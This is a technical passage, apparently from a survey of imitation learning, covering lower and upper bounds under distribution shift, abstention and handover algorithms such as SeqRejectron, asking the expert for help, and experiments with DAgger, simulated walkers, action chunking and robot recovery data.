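Suppose a person records drives in clear weather, and a company then runs the car on a route where there is fog in 20% of the time steps. At each step the car can either brake or keep its speed. Two possible experts act identically in clear weather, but in fog, expert A always brakes, while expert B always keeps its speed so that the cars behind don't run into it.

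Every clear-weather recording is equally likely under A and under B, so the learner produces the same imitator in both cases. If that imitator brakes with probability x in a foggy state, its 0-1 loss there is 1 − x when the expert is A and x when the expert is B. The two losses add to one, so at least one is one half or more.

Now let q be the share of deployment steps spent in states that the expert never visits in training. In the earlier notation, it is the sum of q(s) over all states with p(s) = 0. Adding up over these states gives:

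error against A + error against B ≥ q

The imitator's per-step error against one of the two experts is therefore at least q/2. In the fog example this is 10%, or 120 steps of a 1,200-step drive. The bound holds even with zero training loss and infinitely many demonstrations. Knowing the dynamics does not lower it, because both experts drive in the same fog.

A learner that flips a fair coin in fog and copies the expert elsewhere has an error of exactly q/2 against each expert. If it always brakes in fog instead, it has no error against A and an error of q against B. With ten possible actions and ten experts who each choose a different one in fog, any learner's worst-case error is at least 0.9q.

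Unlike the lower bounds for rare states and for continuous actions, which fall as n grows, this one is the same for every n.

The bound applies only to uncovered states that the car would reach no matter how well it drove, such as fog. In the lane-keeping table, the imitator spent 10% of its time across the line, where the expert never went. The bound does not apply to those states, because that share would fall to zero if the imitator copied the expert accurately enough.

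The horizon can also amplify a floor on the loss. Suppose every episode in the new environment starts at a fork that was absent from the recordings, and a wrong turn ruins all H steps. Only one step in H is uncovered, but the recordings don't show whether the expert would turn left or right. For at least one of these two possible experts, the imitator loses at least H/2 steps per episode on average, which is 600 steps when H = 1,200.

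The argument works only if both experts are possible. If the learner's candidates included A but not B, it would brake in fog without ever having seen any. In general, if two candidate policies agree on every training state and disagree on a share d of deployment steps, the worst-case error is at least d/2. This lower bound therefore depends on what the learner can rule out in advance as well as on what the recordings cover.

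### Thin coverage

This changes if the recordings contain even a little fog. If no state is more than C times as common in deployment as in training, the deployment loss per step is at most Cε, as shown earlier, so it falls to zero with the training loss.

Most real cases mix covered and uncovered states. For any C we like, let q_C be the share of deployment steps in states whose ratio exceeds C. The loss in those states is at most one, so:

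deployment loss per step ≤ C · ε + q_C

In the lane-keeping table, C = 20 covers everything except the 10% of time spent across the line, and ε is 1.3%. The bound is therefore 26% + 10% = 36%, while the actual error is 15.7%. If the same 10% came from a changed environment, cutting ε a hundredfold would lower the bound to 10.3%, and further cuts could not bring it below 10%. The two-expert argument shows that the worst-case error is at least 5%, which is within a factor of two of that limit. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also treats missing overlap as a separate quantity, in a generalization bound that includes a measure of how far two sets of inputs fail to overlap.

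Thin coverage can easily be mistaken for no coverage. Suppose fog appears in one training step in 100,000 but in 20% of deployment steps, making it 20,000 times as common in deployment. To guarantee that errors in fog add at most 1% to the deployment error, the training error would have to be below 0.00005%. A dataset of 5 million steps would contain about 50 foggy ones, too few to teach much, so the deployment error might hardly change as the data grew from 1 million steps to 5 million. But a dataset of 5 billion steps would contain about 50,000 foggy ones. A flat learning curve can therefore reflect either thin coverage or an error that more of the same data would not reduce, and the way to tell is to check which states the data contain.

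### The upper bound for a new domain

Researchers in *domain adaptation* study the same problem for classifiers that learn from labelled examples in one setting and make predictions in another. These classifiers usually also have unlabelled examples from the new setting. The theory assumes that predictions do not affect which inputs come next, so it applies to an imitator only once we fix the distribution of states it meets.

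The standard upper bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any candidate h with two possible outputs:

deployment error of h ≤ ε + V + λ

Here ε is the training error of h. Two candidates may disagree on a different share of inputs in deployment than in training. The *divergence term*, V, is the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of candidates. The *joint-error term*, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and deployment error that any single candidate can achieve.

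The proof compares h with the candidate h* that achieves this lowest total:

1. Whenever h is wrong in deployment, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The deployment error of h is therefore at most that of h* plus their rate of disagreement in deployment.
2. By the definition of V, they disagree in deployment at most V more often than in training.
3. Whenever they disagree in training, at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their training errors.

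Adding these up gives ε + V, plus the two errors of h*, which make up λ.

In the fog example, suppose A and B are the only candidates. They never disagree in training and disagree on 20% of deployment steps, so V is 0.2. Whichever of them is the true expert makes no errors in either setting, so λ is zero. The bound is 20% when the training error is zero, and the floor is 10%.

The joint-error term λ covers a kind of shift that the fog example leaves out: a change in dynamics can change the right action for a given image. Suppose the road is icy in deployment but the camera can't detect ice. A policy that is right in one setting is then wrong in the other, so no candidate can have a low total error across both, and λ is large even if the images look exactly the same.

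A developer can estimate V from unlabelled data, because counting disagreements between candidates does not require the right answers. The estimate converges if the set of candidates is not too complex. Unlabelled data is not enough to estimate λ, which depends on the right answers in deployment.

A few labelled examples from the new setting can reduce the effect of both terms. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyse a learner that gives weight α to its error on those examples and 1 − α to its error on the old ones. This weighted error differs from the deployment error by at most (1 − α)(V + λ). If V + λ is 0.2, a weight of 0.9 limits the difference to at most 0.02. But the learner then relies mostly on a small, noisy sample.

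### Assumptions that are not enough

The upper bound guarantees low error in the new setting only if both V and λ are small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that any learner without labels from the new setting needs both conditions, even under covariate shift, where the right answer for each input stays the same.

Covariate shift and a small V do not guarantee low deployment loss, even together. A version of their example has 2,000 evenly spaced positions on a line, numbered from 0. Training uses only the odd positions, all labeled 0, and deployment uses only the even ones, all labeled 1. Each candidate predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. Any two candidates disagree only between their thresholds, and that stretch contains almost equal shares of the odd and even positions, so V is only 0.001. Covariate shift holds automatically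 because no position occurs in both settings. But a candidate that fits the training data perfectly can predict 1 only at position 0, if anywhere, so it is wrong on at least 99.9% of deployment positions.

Separate candidates could fit the training data and the deployment data, but none fits both, so λ is 0.999. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues note that the same thing would happen if every missing position had a tiny weight. A learner with a realistic amount of data can therefore perform poorly even when the two settings overlap everywhere.

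Covariate shift and a small λ are not sufficient either. In the fog example, if fog covers the whole drive, the learner has to guess at every step. This is true even though the only candidates are A and B, the true expert makes no errors in either setting, and the right action in each state never changes.

A popular remedy is to reweight the training data so that examples common in deployment count for more. Ideally, each state would receive the weight q(s)/p(s). However, the same paper constructs pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, in which reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and ruins it on the other. Reweighting also needs very large samples to give stable estimates, and it can't help where p(s) is zero because there are no examples to reweight.

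Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, make much stronger assumptions. They still assume covariate shift, but also that the two settings are very closely related and that some candidate from a small set makes no errors in deployment. Even so, the number of examples the learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

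This doesn't contradict the ratio bound. The perfect candidate is perfect only in deployment, so every candidate may have a high training error, and multiplying that error by C gives no useful guarantee. The learner would have to connect the right answers in training to the same inputs in deployment, and in a large space the two samples may have no inputs in common. If two samples of 1,000 images are drawn from a trillion equally likely images, the expected number of matches is one-millionth. Each sample would need about a million images for the expected number to reach one.

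For a fixed number of possible inputs, the 2012 result therefore raises the amount of data needed but does not set a minimum deployment loss. Ben-David and Urner also show that in some settings most of this data can be unlabelled examples from deployment, so the labelled sample can be about as small as in ordinary learning.

### Allowing the imitator to stop

These limits all assume that the learner must choose an action in every state. *Abstention* removes that requirement by letting the learner stop or hand over control. In the fog example, a car that pulls over when the fog begins makes no errors against either expert.

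A policy that always stops is safe but useless, so it must stop only in the right places. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues addressed this problem for ordinary classifiers in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Their learner has labelled examples from one setting and unlabelled examples from another, with no assumption about how the two are related. It must rarely abstain in the first setting and rarely give a wrong answer in the second. Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for classifiers that agree with the learner's chosen classifier on the training data but disagree with it on the new data, and abstains wherever they disagree.

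*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends this method to imitation. Running Rejectron separately at each step would work, but the guarantee would need about H² times as many episodes. Their algorithm, SeqRejectron, instead judges stretches of an episode at once. It uses n ordinary demonstrations from the training environment and m recordings of the expert in the new environment that contain states but no actions. For instance, dashcam footage from another city would show the road but not the steering commands.

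For a deterministic expert, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps every candidate policy that matches all the recorded actions.
2. It picks any one of these as the *base policy*, which will do the driving.
3. Using the recordings without actions, it selects small groups of the other surviving candidates to serve as *validators*.
4. It draws several such groups at random and merges them.
5. In deployment, it runs the base policy and stops at the first state where any validator would act differently.

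A simpler rule would stop the car whenever any surviving candidate disagrees with the base policy. The base policy would then never depart from the expert unnoticed, because the expert is a surviving candidate. But a rich set of candidates usually contains one that disagrees in almost any state outside the recordings, so the car would stop all the time, even in its original environment.

Small groups are sufficient because of a symmetry argument. Suppose we draw 20 candidates independently from the same pool and call one the challenger and the other 19 the validators. On any given episode, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the base policy, so the challenger is strictly first at most 5% of the time. A theorem from game theory then guarantees a way of choosing 19 validators at random that keeps this rate at or below 5%, on average, against every possible challenger.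 The expert is one of those challengers, so the algorithm does not need to know which candidate is the expert.

### What SeqRejectron guarantees

Let η be the share of episodes on which the algorithm tolerates a late stop, δ the permitted chance of failure, and R the largest possible cost of an episode. Leaving out a small term for inexact computation, Goel and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ:

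share of training-environment episodes with a stop ≤ Z/n

extra cost before stopping in the new environment ≤ R · (η + √(2ηZ/m) + 3Z/m)

where Z is about log|Π| times the number of validators. The extra cost is relative to an expert who stops under the same rule.

With a million candidates, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, there are up to 280 validators and Z is about 3,900. With 100,000 demonstrations, the imitator stops in at most 3.9% of episodes in its original environment. The limit on extra cost is 23% of R with 100,000 recordings from the new environment and 8% with a million. If m = n and η shrinks as the data grow, both limits fall as 1/√n. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. If the environment does not change, the corresponding limit for behaviour cloning falls as 1/n.

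The horizon does not appear directly because, as in Foster and colleagues' analysis, the imitator and the expert behave identically until they first disagree. The recordings from the new environment therefore provide an estimate of how often the base policy would depart from the expert before a validator objects. Those recordings must show the expert, because footage of someone who drives differently would show the wrong states.

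These limits have no floor, but they cover only what happens before the imitator stops. In the new environment, the share of episodes with a stop is at most Z/n plus the *total variation distance* between the expert's state sequences in the two environments, which is the largest difference between the environments in the probability of any set of sequences. If 20% of drives are foggy throughout and the rest are clear, this distance is 20%. If every drive has fog for a fifth of its length, the distance is 100%, and the car may stop on every trip. Stopping replaces the loss from wrong actions in fog with loss from unfinished drives.

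The main theorem allows any change in dynamics but assumes that the expert follows the same policy in both environments. A driver who brakes earlier on ice satisfies this assumption only if the state includes whether the road is icy. Goel and colleagues also analyse cases where the experts differ or where no candidate matches the expert exactly. If the best candidate departs from the expert in a share g of episodes, both the stopping rate and the extra cost, as a share of R, can remain at order √g even with unlimited data. For g = 1%, √g is 10%, before constant factors.

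### Experts who act at random

Two policies that output probabilities may differ slightly in every state, so stopping at the first difference would mean stopping immediately. The version of SeqRejectron for random experts therefore adds up the differences along the episode. At each step, it calculates the squared Hellinger distance, scaled to lie between zero and one, between each validator's action probabilities and those of the base policy. It stops when the total for any validator exceeds a set budget. If one policy brakes with probability 0.5 and the other with 0.6 at every step, the distance is about 0.005 per step, and the total stays within a budget of 0.1 for 19 steps.

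This version needs much more data. With enough recordings from the new environment, the stopping rate and the extra cost (as a share of R) fall only as 1/n^(1/4), so halving them takes 16 times as many demonstrations.

Goel and colleagues prove that at least an eightfold increase is sometimes necessary. To keep both quantities below r, any learner whose base policy is one of the candidates may need on the order of log|Π|/r³ demonstrations. Their hard problem lasts a single step. In deployment, k states are equally common, but together they make up only about 2r of training. In each state, the expert favors one of two actions with a bias of size 4r, and the learner has to find out which one.

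A learner that stopped in all k states would stop in a fraction of about 2r of training episodes, twice the permitted rate, so it has to act in roughly half of those states. But n demonstrations give it only about 2rn/k examples per state, and detecting a bias of order r takes on the order of 1/r² examples. So n must be of order k/r³, and log|Π| is proportional to k. Enough data solves the problem, since the demonstrations cover all k states, but the bound shows that thin coverage can greatly increase the amount of data needed, even for a learner that is allowed to stop.

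### Handing over to the expert

Stopping is not always safe, for example on a motorway, so Goel and colleagues also consider an expert who takes over when the imitator stops. They tested this in five simulated tasks, training the imitator on 30 demonstrations in the original environment and then changing the environment. The "gap" below is the difference in score between the expert and an imitator that never hands over.

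| Task | Change | Share of gap closed | Handovers in the original environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% of episodes |
| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | Motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

The score does not penalize the imitator for handing control to the expert in the changed environment. A rule that called the expert at the start of every changed episode would close the whole gap, so these results mainly measure how well and how early the imitator detects the change. They are not evidence that it can do the new task by itself.

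The tests approximated the algorithm by using a pool of separately trained networks in place of all surviving candidates. The careful choice of validators clearly mattered only in Pendulum. With handovers limited to 5% of original episodes, carefully chosen validators left 0.2% of the gap there, compared with 27% for validators drawn at random from the pool. In the other four tasks, random validators did about as well.

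Whether the validators could disagree at all mattered more. In BipedalWalker, near-copies of the base policy closed only 16% of the gap, while networks trained to disagree with it on the new recordings closed 51%. In an easier version of Freeway, the expert took the same action in every training state, and the copies never triggered a stop. Networks trained the same way can therefore agree with high confidence in a state where the data do not determine the correct action.

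Handing over also failed when the change did not lead to unfamiliar states. After a single shove at the start of a BipedalWalker episode, the later states resembled those in training, and handing over closed none of the gap.

### Asking for help

SeqRejectron needs recordings from the new environment before deployment. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, avoid this requirement by keeping the expert available during deployment. Their imitator learns throughout a single, endless episode, with no separate training phase. It starts with a possibly infinite list of possible experts and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the real expert acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

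At each step, the imitator considers only the hypotheses with the most weight. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses gives it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the expert with the remaining probability. If one hypothesis gives braking a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.5, the imitator brakes with probability 0.5, keeps its speed with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. With experts A and B as its only hypotheses, it would always ask in the first foggy state. The answer would reveal which expert it was copying, so it would never need to ask about fog again.

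A parameter α sets how much weight a hypothesis needs to be considered. If w is the prior weight of the true expert, the true expert stays under consideration forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For α = w/100, this is 99%. The probability of asking also shrinks over time. If θₜ is that probability at step t and |A| is the number of actions, then:

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12)/α³

The limit applies to the sum over all future steps, so the imitator cannot keep asking at a constant rate. However, α has to be smaller than w, so the limit grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the limit is about 5 × 10¹⁵, which is far too large to predict how often a real system would ask.

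Cohen and colleagues also prove that events that are very unlikely under the expert remain unlikely under the imitator, provided the environment reacts the same way to both. However, their upper bound on the imitator's probability falls much more slowly than the expert's probability. For extremely rare events, squaring the expert's probability, say from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, lowers the bound only about eightfold.

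In a simulated example, the imitator considered about half a million hypotheses about the expert and recommended restaurants for three clients of a travel agency. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. However, the hypotheses included the true expert, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic.

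The number of questions can also be very large for some sets of hypotheses. Suppose there are a million equally likely experts, and each false one differs from the true one at a single decision, with no two differing at the same decision. Each answer then eliminates only one hypothesis. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post presenting the work, described a similar case and concluded that the number of questions must grow as 1/w. A coauthor agreed but called the case preposterous in practice, because ordinary observations would rule out a large share of false hypotheses at once.

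Another comment sketches a way to ask fewer questions if the designer can assume that dangerous hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most b. The imitator acts without asking when the hypotheses that favor one action outweigh the rest by more than b. For deterministic experts and two actions, it asks roughly log(1/b) + b/w questions. With b = 0.001 and w = 0.000001, this is about 1,000 questions instead of a million. The saving depends entirely on an assumption about which hypotheses are plausible, and the demonstrations cannot confirm it.

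### Shifts that are not arbitrary

The two-expert argument has the same issue, since few people would give equal weight to a driver who brakes in fog and one who never does. Real changes of environment usually have some structure. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved impossibility theorems, but they accept that adaptation clearly works in practice when the two settings are related.

One response is to replace the worst case with an average. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025) assumes a probability distribution over combinations of training inputs, deployment inputs and correct labels, and measures a learner by its average deployment error. In the fog example, suppose 95% of experts brake. A learner that always brakes then has an average error of 0.05 × 20% = 1%, compared with the worst-case floor of 10%. Its error is still 20% when the expert is one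 of the other 5%.

This is a fair objection to reading q/2 as a forecast. A network that has never seen fog may well do the right thing because its design or its other training data favour the right rule. But the demonstrations are equally likely under both experts, so the 95% figure has to come from another source, and held-out demonstrations cannot test it.

Two rules that fit the same demonstrations can arise naturally. Pomerleau's network could fit its dirt-road images either by following the road or by keeping its distance from the ditch, and it mainly learned the second. A single recorded trip in the opposite direction could have distinguished the two rules, but more trips in the same direction would not have.

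## Experiments in games, simulated bodies and robots

In 2011, Ross and colleagues measured how much an imitator gains from more recordings of the same kind. They used the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the program used a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels to choose a steering value five times a second. Whenever the kart fell off, the game put it back in the middle of the track. The score was the average number of falls per lap.

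In each of 20 rounds, a person supplied the correct steering for one lap, or about 1,000 images. For behaviour cloning, the person drove every lap. For SMILe and DAgger, learned policies did some or all of the driving after the first round, and the person labelled the resulting images.

Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of training data. SMILe's policy still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, partly because it sometimes picked a bad action at random. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

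Every method fitted the same kind of model, a weighted sum of pixel values. DAgger found weights that kept the kart on the track, so behaviour cloning's failure to improve with more laps was not due to the model being too simple. Ross and colleagues point out that most of the person's laps were very similar and did not help the program learn to recover from its mistakes. After 20 laps, behaviour cloning had about 20,000 images to set about 1,400 weights, so the weights had probably almost settled and another 20 similar laps would have changed them little.

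In Super Mario Bros., the recordings were more varied because the game generated new stages at random. The program decided which of four buttons to press, and the score was the distance Mario covered in a stage, out of about 4,250. Each round added 5,000 examples labelled by the planning program. Behaviour cloning again stagnated, and Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so even with random stages, the recordings never showed how to get free.

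With DAgger, Mario travelled an average distance of 2,980 when the expert had control only in the first round. The average was 3,030 when the expert's share of control halved every round, possibly because the expert sometimes freed Mario when he was stuck, which exposed the learner to more of the stage. Even the better policy covered only about 70% of an average stage. DAgger may be unable to remove some of the remaining shortfall, because the expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state and the learner could not.

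In a third test, on handwriting, the program read a word one letter at a time and used its previous guess as an input for the next. It identified 82% of letters when it ignored the previous letter, 83.6% when it trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5% with DAgger. Mistakes affected later inputs much less than in the other two tests, so DAgger had less to correct. Only 26 of the 154 inputs depended on the program's own guesses, and the image of the next letter was the same whatever it guessed.

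### Longer episodes

If early mistakes lead to further mistakes, an imitator should do worse as episodes get longer. Foster and colleagues tested this on two standard tasks. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for staying upright and moving to the right. The policy receives 17 numbers describing the body and sets six continuous joint actions. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, the policy chooses one of nine actions based on the screen image.

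In both tasks, the expert was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The imitator had the same architecture but started from random weights, so it could represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the reward so that the expert's average total was 1 at every horizon. For a given number of demonstrations, the share of the expert's reward that the imitator lost was almost the same at every horizon in Walker2d and fell slightly as the horizon grew in BeamRider.

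A constant share of lost reward still means that the loss measured in steps grows in proportion to H. That is much slower than growth with H², but the reason is unclear because longer demonstrations also supply more data. A 500-step demonstration contains ten times as many examples as a 50-step one, and Foster and colleagues suspect that this explains the improvement in BeamRider. The extra data could also hide the amplification of errors. Under the quadratic bound, the share of reward lost is at most Hε. If ten times as many examples cut ε to a tenth, Hε stays the same even though each mistake does more damage in a longer episode. The experiment therefore shows that longer episodes did no harm when the demonstrations grew with them, but not what happens at a fixed ε.

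The results agree with the log-loss theorem, in which the horizon does not appear. But the theorem's bound is uninformative with fewer than about a million demonstrations, even for the small Walker2d network, which has roughly 5,700 weights.

In two other tasks, the loss did grow with the horizon H. It grew slightly when a car had to dodge obstacles on a grid to reach a goal H steps ahead, and clearly when a small language model had to close a string of brackets in the correct order. Foster and colleagues attribute this growth to longer tasks needing a more complicated expert. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert network's weight matrices and took the logarithm. This figure rose with H much more for the brackets than for the car. The scoring may also have contributed, since a single collision or misplaced bracket reduced the reward for the whole episode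 to zero, and longer episodes have more chances for such a mistake.

### A stable system that defeats plain cloning

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a version of the system behind their exponential lower bound, in which the expert keeps one coordinate, y, at zero and the demonstrations contain no information about how to correct it. If an imitator copied everything in the recordings but did not respond to y, a deviation would grow by 12.5% per step, compared with 40% in the earlier example. Over 32 steps, it would grow 43-fold.

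Each policy was trained on 8,192 demonstrations and run from 16 starting points with each of five random seeds. The score was the largest value of y so far in the rollout. As training went on, behaviour cloning's loss on held-out demonstrations fell while its deployment loss rose.

Plain cloning drifted further as the rollout went on, and by the end did worse than random actions or no action at all. Random and zero actions produced larger errors at first, but the system settles by itself, so those errors did not build up. Diffusion policies drifted less than plain cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further, but none of the learned policies beat random actions.

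The score in that comparison measures only y. A policy that does nothing keeps y small without copying anything the expert does with the other coordinates, so its good score does not show that it imitates well. The comparison does show that the imitator's own reactions caused the drift.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a larger version of the system, 100 demonstrations, and chunks of one to 16 actions. Every policy reached a training error of at most 10⁻⁶, but the policies that reacted most often still drifted exponentially, while longer chunks limited the drift. Training error could not have predicted this difference. The chunked policies were ordinary networks that predicted several actions, without the stable imagined system that the theory assumes, so the benefit does not seem to depend on enforcing that assumption.

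### Why the two tests disagree

Walker2d and the purpose-built system both have continuous actions, and in both the imitator learned only from recordings of a deterministic expert. Continuous actions alone therefore do not make errors explode.

The most important difference is probably what the recordings contain. In the purpose-built system, longer recordings only add more examples with y at zero. A walking body is harder to keep on one exact path. Its starting posture varies and its feet hit the ground at slightly different moments, so the expert has to adjust, and longer recordings contain more of these adjustments. This explanation is an inference, because Foster and colleagues did not measure how widely the walker's states were spread. It fits a theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error when demonstrations are spread out around the expert's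 path.

The two tests also score imitators differently. Walker2d rewards forward movement, so an imitator's legs can be half a stride out of step with the expert's without losing reward. The other test measures distance from the exact value the expert maintains, so any drift counts as error.

Simchowitz and colleagues designed their system to make plain cloning fail, so the simulation can't be used to estimate how many real tasks share the system's structure. The Walker2d result has the opposite weakness, since it comes from a popular benchmark that nobody chose for its difficulty.

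### Large swings at nearly equal loss

The same walker does show strong amplification when we compare policies from nearby points in training. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) recorded 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each from a trained expert network, using 900 for training and 100 for validation. The dynamics and the expert were deterministic, and the imitator's network was large enough to represent the expert's policy.

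The validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward in rollouts could change by more than half of the maximum between nearby weight updates, while the loss changed by less than 1% of its range.

Block and colleagues trace these swings to *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the standard way to train a neural network. Each update uses a small random batch of examples, here 32, so the change to the weights is partly random. This randomness makes little difference to any single predicted action, but each action affects the next state, so over 1,000 steps it can determine whether the figure walks or falls.

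The swings persisted when every update used fresh demonstrations, so a shortage of data does not explain them. In that run, the reward varied over a range of 0.53 during the middle half of training, on a scale where the expert's reward is 1. Changing the architecture or adding standard regularization did not eliminate the swings either. Using larger batches and shrinking the updates faster did reduce them, which suggests that noise in the updates causes them.

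The most effective remedy was to deploy an average of recent weights. If θ is the current set of weights and θ̃ the average, then after each update:

θ̃ ← (1 − γ) · θ̃ + γ · θ

where γ is a small number. The average changes slowly, and random pushes in different directions largely cancel. Training itself continues from θ, so the method costs little.

The table shows how averaging and additional demonstrations affected one network. Rewards are from the middle half of training and are given as shares of the expert's reward. The swing is the difference between the highest and lowest of these rewards. Each figure is the median of three runs.

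| Demonstrations, n | Final validation loss | Mean reward | Swing | Mean reward, averaged weights | Swing, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.023 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 900 | 0.016 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

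In this experiment, increasing the number of clean demonstrations beyond ten removed most of the loss, whereas in the racing game 20 times more clean driving made no difference. Averaging the model's weights helped about as much as doubling the data when there were 100 demonstrations, but it did almost nothing when there were ten, because averaging cannot supply information that the recordings lack.

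Block and colleagues also analyse a simple model of the swings. In it, the reward is nearly full while the weights stay within a threshold distance of the best ones, and collapses beyond it, as when a walker leans too far. With updates of a fixed size, SGD never settles on the best weights but keeps jumping around them. Its typical distance from them depends on the size of the updates, however many demonstrations there are. If that distance exceeds the threshold, the policy often fails. Averaging the weights reduces the distance and can bring it back below the threshold.

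This floor is different because it comes from the optimizer, and a developer can lower it without collecting more data. In the walker experiments, it mattered mainly while training was under way. The updates shrank towards zero by the end of training, and with 200 or more demonstrations the final policy matched the expert's reward even without averaging. The risk is greater for a developer who stops early or keeps the updates large.

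The effect also varies between tasks. Swings were much milder for a simulated ant and humanoid. But a 270-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories could continue the same story differently from one update to the next.

Foster and colleagues found a closer relationship between loss and reward in one of their own Walker2d runs, with 500 demonstrations of 500 steps. With log loss, the validation loss was a good guide to reward over the run as a whole. With squared loss, some policies had about the same validation loss but quite different rewards. The squared Hellinger distance between whole episodes predicted reward well in both cases, but estimating it requires rollouts, so it cannot replace a test in the environment.

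### Executing several actions at once

Zhang and colleagues trained networks to predict between four and 32 actions at a time, then varied how many of those actions a simulated robot arm executed before its next observation. Each network's weights and training loss were the same in every condition, so only deployment could account for a difference in its success.

The task was to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it. The expert was a network that observed the full state and acted deterministically. This ruled out two common explanations for the benefit of chunking, that it helps with hidden information or with demonstrators who switch between strategies. Each setting had three separately trained networks and 50 rollouts per network.

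With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. The number of actions the network predicted mattered less than the number it executed. Success fell for the longest chunks, probably because executing 32 actions at 20 per second leaves the arm without new observations for about 1.6 seconds. The arm had a built-in position controller, which chunking appears to need.

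### Noise while the expert acts

Zhang and colleagues tested the other remedy from their theory for bodies that are unstable without feedback. It adds random noise to the expert's actions but records the actions the expert intended. They used two simulated bodies, a runner called HalfCheetah and a Humanoid, in 300-step episodes. Half of the demonstrations had no added noise. They trained five imitators for each setting and tested each on 100 episodes.

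Plain behaviour cloning was the zero-noise case. In HalfCheetah, large enough noise improved the reward substantially, matching both DAgger and DART, an earlier method that fits the noise to the imitator's errors. All the methods had the same total number of demonstrations, but DAgger and DART divided theirs into five rounds and retrained after each, while the simpler method of adding noise used only one round. In Humanoid, it sometimes did better than the other two.

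At the largest setting, the useful noise shifted each joint command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. Recording the disturbed action instead of the intended one ruined performance, because the imitator then learned the noise too. The exact share of clean demonstrations mattered little once there were enough noisy ones. In Humanoid, disturbed experts sometimes fell and ended the episode early, which limited how much noise could be used. Zhang and colleagues set the maximum noise at the point where these falls reduced the number of recorded steps by 20%.

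The improvement depends on the expert responding to the disturbance. Block and colleagues instead tried adding noise to existing recordings, which creates new inputs without recording how the expert would respond to them. With 900 demonstrations of the walker, a noise scale of 0.01 lowered the final reward from 1.00 to 0.77. In their small informal test, DART, which does record the expert's responses, considerably reduced the swings in reward.

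These experts were networks that could respond sensibly to hundreds of large random pushes. A person operating a robot may not be able to do the same.

### Recorded corrections on physical robots

On physical robots, researchers often collect corrections deliberately. *RaC* (2025) describes a method for long tasks in which a person watches the robot and takes over when something goes wrong. The person first brings the robot back to a familiar situation (*recovery*), then performs the part of the task that had failed (*correction*). Recording stops there, because continuing to later parts of the task would take time away from fixing the earlier ones.

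As in DAgger, the policy's own mistakes determine which states go into the data. But here the person controls the robot during the intervention and can see whether each movement works, which avoids the problem of labelling actions that have no effect. Policies trained on these recordings learned to back out of a failure and try again, and *RaC* reports better performance for the amount of data collected.

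*EgoRecovery* (2026) collects some of its recovery data without the robot. People set up typical failures and fix them with their own hands while a camera records from their point of view. An operator produced more than ten times as much usable recovery data per hour this way as by controlling the robot remotely. A human hand moves differently from a gripper, so the method extracts the intended correction from the video and uses it to guide the robot instead of copying the hand's movement.

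The tests on a real robot controlled for the amount of training data. The robot recovered from failures better with this method than when its training data included human recordings of successful performances, which is close to a comparison between corrections and more clean demonstrations. The method also did better than robot recoveries alone. Adding the human recoveries directly to the training data worked less well than the full method, so covering the right states accounts for only part of the gain. The tests measured recovery specifically, and a robot that rarely fails would benefit less.

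The two projects differ on where failures should come from. *RaC* describes staged failures as possible but less effective than interventions during the robot's own attempts. Staging takes much less effort per example, but someone has to guess which failures the robot will produce, as Pomerleau did when he chose how far to shift the road images.

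## Language models trained on expert text and expert agents

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training it to predict the next token of text by people or stronger models is behaviour cloning. Ramos, Alves and Martins (2026), in *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set out the correspondence. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment only adds that token to the end of the text. If x is the prompt and yₜ is the expert's token at step t, the loss on one demonstration is the log loss summed over its H tokens:

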